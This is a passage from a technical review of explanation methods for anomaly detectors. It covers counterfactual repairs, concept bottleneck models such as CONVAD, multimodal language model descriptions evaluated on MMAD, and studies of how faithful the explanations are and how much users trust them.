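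Their generator receives the image, a target anomaly score and a number specifying the kind of change to make. During training, a second network helps it learn to produce realistic images, and a third distinguishes the kinds of change so that the generator learns to make them different. Other loss terms penalize unnecessary changes. For larger photographs, they combine the generator with Stable Diffusion, an image model that follows text prompts.

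In a version of the example with red instead of pink, a heatmap marked the horizontal bar of an anomalous seven, because a one has no such bar. It did not show that the colour was also abnormal, whereas the counterfactuals showed both abnormalities. Heatmaps would generally have trouble with this, since highlighting the whole digit would not tell users whether its colour or its shape was wrong.

Counterfactuals can also show what a detector relied on. When Liznerski and colleagues made ships the normal class in a set of small photographs, the counterfactuals for two of three detectors often kept an object similar to the original anomaly and changed the background. The detectors accepted these pictures as normal, so Liznerski and colleagues conclude that the detectors relied mostly on the background. This resembles the Clever Hans effect, and users could see it in the pictures without examining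 the detector's calculations. But by a standard measure of realism, one detector's counterfactuals were three times as far from real normal images as the anomalies were. That detector may have accepted them because of oddities absent from real photographs.

The detectors also scored many of the counterfactuals for plain handwritten digits as somewhat anomalous. The AUROC between counterfactuals and normal images, ideally about 0.5, was 0.72 to 0.82 on these digits, compared with 0.44 to 0.55 on the small photographs. The generator sometimes changed both the colour and the digit when one change would have been enough.

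Liznerski and colleagues disagree with Ji and colleagues about manufacturing defects. Liznerski's method can repair the defects in MVTec AD, but his team thinks the results add little insight because the detector's behaviour is already easier to understand on this dataset. This is plausible for a researcher looking at a scratched surface, but less so for a new worker looking at a crowded circuit board.

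### Changing only a few sensors

A repaired version of sensor data can be hard to read if every signal has changed a little. In *Counterfactual Explanation for Auto-Encoder Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, a study from the truck maker Scania and Swedish research institutions, Srinivasan, Ravi and colleagues (2024) therefore adjust only the signals from sensors whose reconstruction error stays high for more than 90 per cent of the time window. Their system changes these signals in small steps to lower the anomaly score.

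The researchers compared this with adjusting all the sensors and with showing the autoencoder's reconstruction. They used SKAB, which has eight signals from a water pump test rig, and a dataset with 11 signals from a truck.

| Method | SKAB: accepted as normal | SKAB: signals changed | Truck: accepted as normal | Truck: signals changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
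| Repair of all sensors | 72% | 100% | 93% | 99% |
| Repair of selected sensors | 67% | 16% | 99% | 17% |

Limiting the repair to a few sensors reduced accuracy somewhat on SKAB but not on the truck data. On average, the limited repair changed one or two signals instead of all of them.

In one truck recording, signal 7 had gone flat, and the repair replaced the flat line with a curve that followed signal 8. A mark on signal 7 would have located the anomaly but not shown how the signal should have behaved. In normal data, the two signals had a correlation of 0.99, and repairs of this kind of anomaly restored it to 0.93. An engineer who knows that the two signals should move together could conclude that the sensor for signal 7 is broken.

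However, a successful repair does not mean that the alarm was right. On SKAB, the detector raised 2,788 correct alarms and 1,573 false ones, and Srinivasan and colleagues obtained a repair that the detector accepted for 68 per cent of each. Seeing a tidy "corrected" signal therefore gives a user no more reason to believe the alarm, but may well make the alarm more convincing.

### Repairs of medical images and ECGs

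A repaired ECG trace could resolve some of the ambiguities of a heatmap, such as what is wrong with the highlighted T wave that Arends and colleagues describe. If the repaired T wave were lower but had the same timing, a doctor could tell that the height was the problem. If it ended earlier, the problem would be the QT interval. If the original trace had a PR interval of 260 milliseconds, the repaired one would have a shorter interval that the doctor could measure.

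Rhythm disorders would be harder to repair this way. To turn atrial fibrillation into a normal rhythm, a model would have to move most of the heartbeats and add the missing P waves. The mask would cover nearly the whole recording, so the similarity property would preserve almost none of the original, and the result could be a normal ECG with little connection to the patient.

Medical researchers have a similar idea, the pseudo-healthy image, which shows how a patient's scan might look without the disease. *Lesion region inpainting* (2024), on brain infections, requires that such an image contain no signs of disease and keep the healthy regions intact, so that it still represents the same person. These requirements closely match those of Ji and colleagues, who require improvement inside the mask and similarity outside it.

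In *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection* (2025), 16 radiologists each rated 180 brain images, of which 150 were produced by AI and 30 were real scans without disease. The real scans were rated only slightly more realistic. One method's images looked about as healthy as real scans but varied little, which could be a problem for a repair, since it should show the patient's own brain rather than a generic healthy one. The radiologists did not see the original scans, so the study could not test whether a repair preserved the patient's anatomy or helped anyone explain an abnormality.

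Cardiologists have also had trouble recognising artificial ECGs. In *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder* (2026), three cardiologists sorted 50 ECGs into real and generated ones and were right 52, 44 and 44 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give. The network was filling in missing leads, not repairing abnormal recordings, but the result suggests that a model can produce convincing ECG traces. This matters because *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (2026) names realism as the main difficulty with counterfactuals. Even a convincing trace can be a wrong repair, for example if it removes a harmless peculiarity of the patient's heart along with the disease.

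Doctors could also use counterfactuals to check a model against medical knowledge. *MiMICRI* (2024) gives the example of a classifier that predicts high blood pressure from heart scans. Doctors expect high blood pressure to thicken the muscle of the left ventricle, so they could make the muscle thinner in the scan and see whether the predicted risk falls. If it didn't, they would have reason to doubt the model.

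Most of these medical counterfactuals explain classifiers, which can also guide changes from healthy to diseased. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) describes altering a healthy person's retinal image to show how it would look with a disease, which could help train doctors or inform patients. A detector trained only on normal images has not learned what any particular disease looks like, so it could guide changes towards health but not towards a chosen disease.

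### Testing explanations with a simulated analyst

Studies with doctors or engineers are expensive, so researchers sometimes replace the person with a model. In *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015) imagine an analyst who sees a flagged item's features one at a time, in the order the explanation gives, and stops once confident that the item is a real anomaly. They consider an explanation better if the analyst needs fewer features to reach that point.

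Their simulated analyst is a set of classifiers, one for each combination of features, trained on items labelled normal or anomalous. After each new feature, the matching classifier estimates the probability that the item is normal. The analyst recognises the anomaly once this probability falls to a set threshold. Because the right threshold is unknown, the researchers average the results for 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

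Suppose the probability is 0.60 after one feature, 0.25 after two and 0.08 after three. An analyst with a threshold of 0.3 needs two features, and analysts with thresholds of 0.2 or 0.1 need three. The explanation's score is (2 + 3 + 3)/3, or about 2.7 features. If another explanation put the third feature first and the probability dropped to 0.08 after that feature alone, its score would be 1.

Siddiqui and colleagues ran this test on more than 10,000 small datasets derived from seven larger ones. All their methods for ordering features beat a random order. They recommend starting with the feature whose value the detector assigns the lowest probability, then repeatedly adding whichever feature makes the combination least probable. On a separate set of network intrusions with 41 features, the simulated analyst needed only about one feature on average.

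On three of the seven datasets, however, the best possible choice of features did much better than any of the researchers' methods. When the researchers replaced the detector's probabilities with the simulated analyst's own, the recommended method came very close to the best possible result on all but one dataset. Most of the shortfall had therefore come from the detector, because the features it rated as unusual differed from those that identified real anomalies. No way of explaining the detector's output could fully correct this.

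A simulated analyst has limits as a stand-in for a person. It has already learned from labelled anomalies, so it can't represent a new worker who doesn't know what a defect looks like. It also treats every feature as equally easy to understand. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a different model of the analyst might change the results. They also counted only real anomalies, so their evaluation wouldn't penalize an explanation for making false alarms look convincing.

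Researchers could adapt the method to repairs. They could train one classifier to name the type of defect from a photograph and its anomaly map, and another to do so from the repair as well. If the second did better on new photographs, the repair would contain useful information about the defect that the first classifier had not found in the map. This test would not rely on the detector's assessment of its own repair, but it would not show whether people could use that information. An experiment like the one at Siemens could test this by giving two groups of workers the same heatmaps, adding repairs for one group, and asking both to name each defect as well as approve or reject the board.

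## Can a detector say in words what is abnormal?

A repaired picture shows the user a difference but leaves the user to name it. A description in words could name it for them. "Cracked shell" names a kind of defect and "one nut instead of two" states a broken rule, and an anomaly map can do neither. But a description, even a true one, explains an alarm only if it depends on the calculation that raised the alarm.

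### Predictions made only from named concepts

A concept is a property people can name, such as "crack" or "uneven tone". A concept bottleneck model scores every concept on a fixed list, then computes its prediction from those scores alone:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the input, g is a network that scores the concepts, ĉ is the list of scores, and f turns the scores into the prediction ŷ. Because f never receives the image, the image can affect the prediction only through the concept scores. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) used this design to identify birds from 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and to grade arthritis in knee X-rays.

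The design lets users correct the model. Suppose a model for hazelnuts multiplies the crack score by 3, adds the uneven-tone score, and flags any nut with a total above 2. One nut gets 0.9 for "crack" and 0.2 for "uneven tone", so its total is 2.9 and the model flags it. An inspector who sees that the model mistook a shadow for a crack can set the crack score to 0. The total drops to 0.2, and the model accepts the nut. PatchCore's users cannot make this kind of correction because its features have no names.

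The explanation is only as good as the match between a score and its name. Developers usually train both parts together, using a loss that penalises wrong predictions and wrong concepts:

L = L(prediction) + λ × (sum of L(concept) over all concepts)

If the weight λ is small, the network can learn to raise the "crack" score on any defective nut, cracked or not, because this improves the prediction. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) acknowledges that results depend heavily on this weight, and that larger values hold the network more firmly to the experts' concepts. Developers can also train f separately on the true concept labels, so it never learns to use extra information hidden in the scores.

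### CONVAD's two branches

Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, adapted the design to industrial inspection. Their detector, CONVAD, has two branches:

- The concept branch scores the concepts and computes from them the probability that the image is anomalous.
- The visual branch produces an anomaly map. It is a second network that learns, from normal images only, to reproduce the concept branch's internal features. The map shows where it fails to do so.

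For each image, the user sees the verdict, the heatmap and a list of concepts. CONVAD ranks the concepts by multiplying each score by the weight the predictor gives it. This measures each concept's contribution to the verdict exactly if the predictor only adds up the weighted scores. The paper's supplement describes the predictor as a small network with eight neurons, so the ranking may be approximate.

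Stropeni and colleagues trained the two parts of the concept branch together. Training them separately would have made the link between names and scores safer, and it lowered image AUROC on MVTec AD only from 0.97 to 0.96.

Inspection datasets do not come with concept labels, so the researchers used Gemma 3, a language model that can read images, to write them:

1. Gemma 3 described 5 per cent of the images, including every type of defect, and extracted up to five yes-or-no properties from each description.
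2. It merged similar properties, which reduced a few hundred to fewer than fifty.
3. It went through all the images and marked each concept as present or absent.

The researchers checked 400 images by hand and agreed with 91.3 per cent of the labels. But most defect concepts are absent from most images, so a labeller can reach high accuracy while missing many of the concepts that are present. For hazelnut defect concepts, accuracy was 92 per cent, but average precision was only 71 per cent and recall 72 per cent. Gemma 3 had particular trouble with diffuse properties such as "uneven tone".

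The prompts to Gemma 3 also specified whether the item was defective and what the defect was, so some labels may describe what a crack usually looks like instead of what the photograph shows.

### Training on real or artificial defects

A concept bottleneck cannot learn the concept "crack" from images of flawless nuts. CONVAD therefore needs defective examples, unlike PatchCore, but they can be artificial. An expert lists the likely defects, and an image-editing model adds them to photographs of normal parts. The table gives image AUROC on MVTec AD with different training images.

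| Defects used in training | Concept branch | Visual branch | Both branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Artificial, plus one real example of each type | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Artificial only | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

When trained only on artificial defects, the combined detector did worse than both its own visual branch and a version of PatchCore that used the same small feature network and scored 0.86 without training on any defects. The benefit of words therefore came with lower accuracy, unless the developers had real defects to train on.

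Results varied widely between products. Artificial defects worked very well for hazelnuts, with an AUROC of 0.99. For metal nuts it was 0.66, because the concept branch scored most of the real bends, scratches and stains similarly to normal nuts. Adding one real example of each defect type raised the AUROC for metal nuts to 0.84, and adding three raised it to 0.89.

### A defect that matches no concept

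A fixed list of concepts can describe a new kind of defect only if the defect shares a property with known ones. *Detect, Classify, Act* (2025), which uses multimodal language models to name defect types, likewise lists as a key limitation that it relies on a closed set of user-defined classes.

CONVAD uses its visual branch as a fallback. The branch gives a verdict of 0 or 1, and the final score is the larger of that verdict and the concept branch's probability:

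s(x) = max(visual verdict, concept probability)

Suppose a metal nut has an oily film and no concept on the list fits it. The concept branch gives a probability of 0.1, but the visual branch gives 1, so the final score is 1 and CONVAD flags the nut. The user sees a heatmap and a ranked list of concepts. The list reflects the concept branch's low score, but the nut was flagged because of the visual branch. The user still knows only where the anomaly is, and the list may suggest a wrong reason for it.

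Stropeni and colleagues report that the concept branch determines the final prediction for 88 to 91 per cent of images. That share includes normal images, which make up most of MVTec AD. On these, the visual branch usually outputs 0, so the concept branch determines the prediction. The visual branch could therefore determine a much larger share of the alarms than of all predictions.

The researchers could have made the detector more accurate by giving the visual branch more influence. With artificial defects only, a learned combination of the branches raised the AUROC from 0.81 to as much as 0.91, but reduced agreement with the concept branch's verdicts from 87 to 77 per cent of images. They kept the simple maximum because their explanations are faithful only to the concept branch. A developer could instead use the more accurate combination and tell the user when an alarm did not come from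 the listed concepts.

### Correcting the concepts

Stropeni and colleagues also simulated an expert who corrects CONVAD's concept scores, starting with the most uncertain. They used the version trained on artificial defects. For most products, detection became nearly perfect once the simulated expert had corrected most of the concepts, but detection got worse for transistors and toothbrushes, which have few concepts.

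These results probably exaggerate how much a real inspector could add. The simulated expert used the "true" concept labels, which Gemma 3 had generated after being told whether each item was defective, so the corrections gave the detector part of the right answer. A real inspector who could correctly tick "crack" would usually know already that the nut was defective. Corrections seem more useful for finding out why the detector made an error, for example because it often mistakes shadows for cracks.

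### The CONVAD user study

Stropeni and colleagues compared CONVAD's explanations with those of AnomalyGPT and Anomaly-OV, two detectors that use language models to write free text. The 32 participants were graduate students and researchers, who did not need to know the products. They gave 582 responses, roughly 194 per detector.

For each response, a participant saw a photograph, the detector's prediction and its explanation, and answered two questions: did the prediction appear correct, and was the explanation helpful? The researchers combined the answers as follows:

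- An explanation was **effective** if the participant found it at least partly helpful and judged correctly whether the prediction was right.
- It was **misleading** if the participant found it at least partly helpful but judged the prediction wrongly.
- It was **useless** if the participant found it unhelpful or was unsure about the prediction.

| | AnomalyGPT | Anomaly-OV | CONVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
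| Effective | 33.2% | 60.7% | 73.5% |
| Misleading | 18.4% | 11.7% | 3.1% |
| Useless | 48.4% | 27.6% | 23.5% |

Participants' judgements of the predictions account for most of CONVAD's advantage over Anomaly-OV. Participants found 84.2 per cent of CONVAD's explanations and 81.7 per cent of Anomaly-OV's at least partly helpful, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Accuracy alone could produce much of the pattern in the table. Suppose participants believe every prediction and call every explanation helpful. If a detector is right on 95 per cent of the images, 95 per cent of its explanations count as effective and 5 per cent as misleading. If it is right on 85 per cent, the figures are 85 and 15, even if the explanations are identical. The researchers did not control for accuracy, since they left each detector's error rate as it was and mostly showed different images for different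 detectors.

Participants also saw heatmaps with CONVAD and AnomalyGPT but not with Anomaly-OV, which doesn't produce them. No group saw heatmaps alone. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the concepts helped or participants simply looked where the heatmap pointed and noticed the defect. AnomalyGPT's poor result shows that a heatmap doesn't guarantee a good rating, but AnomalyGPT's text may have lowered its rating.

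Researchers could show two groups the same images, predictions and heatmaps, and give only one group the concepts. This would test whether naming the abnormal property helps users more than showing only its location.

### Counting the parts

Concepts such as "crack" work well for describing damaged surfaces, but when parts are missing or extra, a count is often the best explanation. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* describes a detector that can report, for example, that it found no labels on a bottle that should have two.

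The developers supply a few words for each product, such as "screw", "nut" and "washer". An existing segmentation model, SAM3, finds the objects that match each word, and the detector counts them. SAM3 attaches a confidence to every object, so the detector counts at five confidence levels instead of relying on one. It then compares each count with the counts in normal images:

s = sum over counts j of wⱼ × |cⱼ − μⱼ| / σⱼ

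Here cⱼ is the count in the new image, and μⱼ and σⱼ are its mean and standard deviation in normal images. The weight wⱼ is lower for counts that vary a lot among normal images.

Suppose a normal bag holds two nuts and the new bag holds one. If σ is 0.3, the paper's formula gives a weight of about 0.79, and the missing nut adds about 2.6 to the score. If SAM3 counts nuts so erratically that σ is 1, the weight drops to about 0.25 and the missing nut adds only 0.25. In one screw-bag example, SAM3 found different numbers of nuts in two normal bags with identical contents, so a user might read "1 nut instead of 2" about a bag that contains both.

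Besides the counting branch, the detector has two branches that compare an image's overall mix of visual elements with that of normal images, and two that compare patches as PatchCore does. The detector divides each branch's score by a value that 99 per cent of normal images stay below, so a result above 1 is unusual for any branch. It calls the anomaly logical if the counting and overall-mix branches exceed 1 by more in total than the two patch branches do, and structural otherwise.

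The stated type was right for 73.8 per cent of anomalies on average, but there were only two types to choose from. Accuracy ranged from 81.5 per cent for breakfast boxes to 52.9 per cent for pushpins, which is hardly better than chance. These figures cover only the type, not how often the reported counts were right.

The count may also not be why the detector flagged the anomaly. When the detector calls an anomaly logical, it reports the most unusual count, even if one of the overall-mix branches contributed more to the score. Removing the counting branch lowered AUROC on logical anomalies only from 0.890 to 0.856, so the other branches can detect many of them without counting. Some broken rules don't involve numbers. For example, if a juice bottle carries the wrong fruit icon, every count could be normal.

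### Descriptions from multimodal language models

A multimodal language model accepts pictures as well as text. One network converts the picture into lists of numbers, and the language model uses these and the user's question to generate an answer word by word. The model needs no list of concepts and can describe a defect in whatever terms it has learned.

According to *A Survey on Foundation-Model-Based Industrial Defect Detection* (2025), AnomalyGPT was the first to apply large models of this kind to anomaly detection. Users can ask it follow-up questions. Anomaly-OV, from *Towards Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection and Reasoning with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), has a specialised component that is trained to recognise anomalies before the whole model is trained to answer questions about them. It works on products that were not in its training data, but it relies on general knowledge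 to judge what is normal. As Stropeni and colleagues point out, such a model may therefore flag a discolouration that every item of the product shares.

The survey also describes LogiCode, in which a language model works out rules from normal images and writes Python code to check them. This ties the verbal explanation more closely to the decision, because the rule that triggers an alarm, such as one requiring two nuts, is also the reason for it.

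*AD-Copilot* (2026) gives two reasons why general multimodal models do poorly at inspection. They learn mostly from web images, which look very different from factory images, and they encode each picture separately, so much of the fine detail is lost before they can compare a part with a reference. *CAVE* (2025) found a similar gap between detecting anomalies and explaining them in pictures of odd everyday situations. When told what the anomaly was, all the models could explain why it was odd more than 80 per cent of the time. They did nearly as well on anomalies they had failed to detect, so they often had the relevant knowledge but did not use it when processing the picture.

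### Results on MMAD

*MMAD* (2024) introduced the standard benchmark for these models in industrial inspection. It has 8,366 images and 39,672 multiple-choice questions, divided into seven tasks. Two concern the product itself, and the table below lists the other five. The first models tested lacked industrial knowledge and struggled to compare images in detail.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Inspect Before You Decide*, built a system called EVAD that makes an existing model, Qwen3-VL-8B, look more closely. The model first answers from the whole picture and names up to three parts worth checking. EVAD finds these parts and examines up to 16 further regions, zooming in for detail or out for context. For each region, the model compares the part with a normal reference image, writes down what it sees and gives three ratings between 0 and 1. EVAD combines them:

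Δ = V × (A − N)

V is how clear the view of a region is, A is how strongly the region suggests a defect, and N is how strongly it suggests a normal part. A clear view of a bent lead might get V = 0.9, A = 0.8 and N = 0.1, so Δ is 0.63. EVAD selects up to three regions with large positive or negative values of Δ, and the model uses them to reconsider its first answer.

| Percentage correct | Is there a defect? | What type? | Where? | Description | Analysis | Average of all seven tasks |
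|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 95.2 | 75.0 | 92.3 | 83.3 | 94.2 | 86.7 |
| Ordinary people | 86.9 | 66.3 | 85.6 | 71.3 | 81.5 | 78.7 |
| EVAD | 78.9 | 76.0 | 71.6 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 73.9 | 67.2 | 80.0 | 86.3 | 81.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0 | 64.9 | 62.3 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 73.1 | 62.3 | 60.3 | 69.1 | 80.1 | 74.5 |
| AnomalyGPT | 65.6 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 36.9 | 32.1 | 36.5 |

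EVAD beats ordinary people on average and matches experts at naming the type of defect. But it is worse than ordinary people at deciding whether there is a defect, and much worse at locating one. *AD-Copilot* reports a slightly higher average, 82.3 per cent. The comparison leaves out the newest general models, which may do better.

Anomaly maps, by contrast, locate defects but can't name them, so a factory could use a conventional detector to find the anomaly and a language model to describe it. The description would be a separate judgment of the marked region and would not explain how the detector reached its score.

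Multiple-choice questions also make explaining easier, because a model that picks "bent lead" from a short list might not have come up with it unprompted. *RobustMAD* (2026) criticises MMAD for using this format when inspectors ask open questions. In *MMR-AD*, Yao, Qian and colleagues (2026) conclude from their own benchmark that general multimodal models still fall far short of what industry requires.

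### Is the description true?

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AnomalyJev*, asked 11 models whether a product had a defect, what type it was and where it was, and collected 11,586 free-text explanations. A small language model extracted the claims from each explanation, and a program compared them with the known type and location. The researchers calculated two scores from 0 to 1. The first measures whether the claims are true. They call it "faithfulness", but "correctness" is a better name here. The second, completeness, measures how much of the known information the explanation covers.

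Suppose a part has a scratch on the left. "There is a defect" gets 1 for correctness, because it contains no false claim, but only 0.5 for completeness. "There is a dent on the left" gets 0.5 for correctness, because the type is wrong, and 0.75 for completeness, because the location is right. A vague answer can therefore score high on correctness. AnomalyGPT ranked first on correctness largely because its formulaic answers contain few details that could be wrong, although it often reported anomalies that were not there. In the CONVAD study, participants found 44.2 per cent of its explanations unhelpful.

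Models built for anomaly detection did not explain defects significantly better than general ones. Their average correctness was 0.503, against 0.439 for the general models, and their average completeness was 0.543, against 0.514. All the models did worse on MVTec LOCO, the dataset with logical anomalies, where completeness ranged from 0.36 to 0.49, compared with 0.50 to 0.75 on MVTec AD. Yet logical anomalies are the kind that words could help most to explain, because they often have no clear location.

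Developers who use another language model to grade the explanations may overestimate their quality. *O-VAD* (2026) used GPT-4o to judge descriptions of anomalies in ten industrial videos. GPT-4o favoured one model's fluent but often factually wrong text, which human experts marked down.

Words can also describe anomalies in sensor data. *Tiny but Trusted* (2026) trained a model to explain anomalies in time series plots with terms such as "spike", "drop" and "trend change". A word like "drop" gives the direction of the deviation, which maps based on squared error don't show. Six volunteers compared the model's explanations of 25 plots from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They judged the trained model's explanations to be better supported by the plots and less likely to contain unsupported claims.

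### Is the stated reason the real one?

A description of an anomaly can be accurate and still misstate why the model gave its answer, just as a heatmap can mark a real defect that did not cause the alarm.

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, tested for this with 120 pairs of everyday pictures and questions. Their procedure has four steps:

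1. The model answers a question about a picture and then gives its reasons.
2. A language model picks out the visual features that the reasons mention.
3. An image editor changes one of these features and leaves the rest of the picture alone.
4. The model answers the question again and explains its new answer.

A feature passes if the new answer fits the change and the new explanation reflects it. Even the best of five models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, often cited features that failed the test, scoring 0.67 out of 1. The worst, Llama 3.2 Vision, scored 0.44.

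The scores are uncertain, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's score dropped to 0.56 when a different language model ran the analysis. The test can also be too strict. One of the paper's sample instructions is to replace a stethoscope with headphones on a man identified as a doctor, who also wears a white coat. A model could reasonably still answer "doctor" because of the coat, even if the stethoscope had also influenced its first answer.

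Researchers could apply the test to inspection by repairing the crack a model cites and asking it again whether the part is defective. An experiment on EVAD hints at what they might find. When Chen and colleagues replaced the regions EVAD had selected with random ones from those it had examined, average accuracy on three tasks fell only from 75.5% to 74.5%. The regions EVAD selects as evidence may therefore not be the ones that determine its answer.

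Concept bottlenecks have an advantage here because their predictions depend on the concept scores by design, whereas a free-text explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it.

### A caption for the circuit-board heatmap

Developers can also keep an existing detector and have a language model explain its heatmap. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel tested captions written by a language model on 128 people recruited online in August 2026. Each participant rated seven explanatory graphics twice, once with a caption by GPT-5.6 Sol and once without. On five-point scales, captions raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01.

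The largest gain in perceived understanding, 0.53 points, was for the circuit-board heatmap, even though its caption said that the heatmap does not show why the anomaly occurred. The caption also told inspectors to look for "a missing, incorrect, misaligned, or faulty component", which covers nearly every problem a component can have.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the picture and some background information, but no access to the detector's calculations. Its caption could therefore teach people how to read a heatmap, which is useful for beginners, but could not explain why the detector flagged the board. Participants nevertheless agreed more strongly that they understood how the model worked. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most.

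The caption gave participants another reason to trust the prediction. It ended with the accuracy gains from the Siemens experiment, because the researchers had asked for such figures in their prompt, where available. Those gains are evidence that heatmaps help workers in general, but a participant might take them as evidence that the detector was right about this board.

Nearly all of the increase in trust was statistically associated with the increase in perceived understanding. The researchers accept that participants may have understood more or only felt that they did. They did not test participants' comprehension or decisions. Participants spent only about 5 per cent longer on pages with captions, a difference that was not statistically significant, so some may have read the captions only briefly.

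Higher trust is an improvement only when the prediction is right. An experiment with false alarms could show whether captions help people reject them or make them easier to believe. If a detector flags a board because of dust, an instruction in the caption to look for a faulty component could have either effect.
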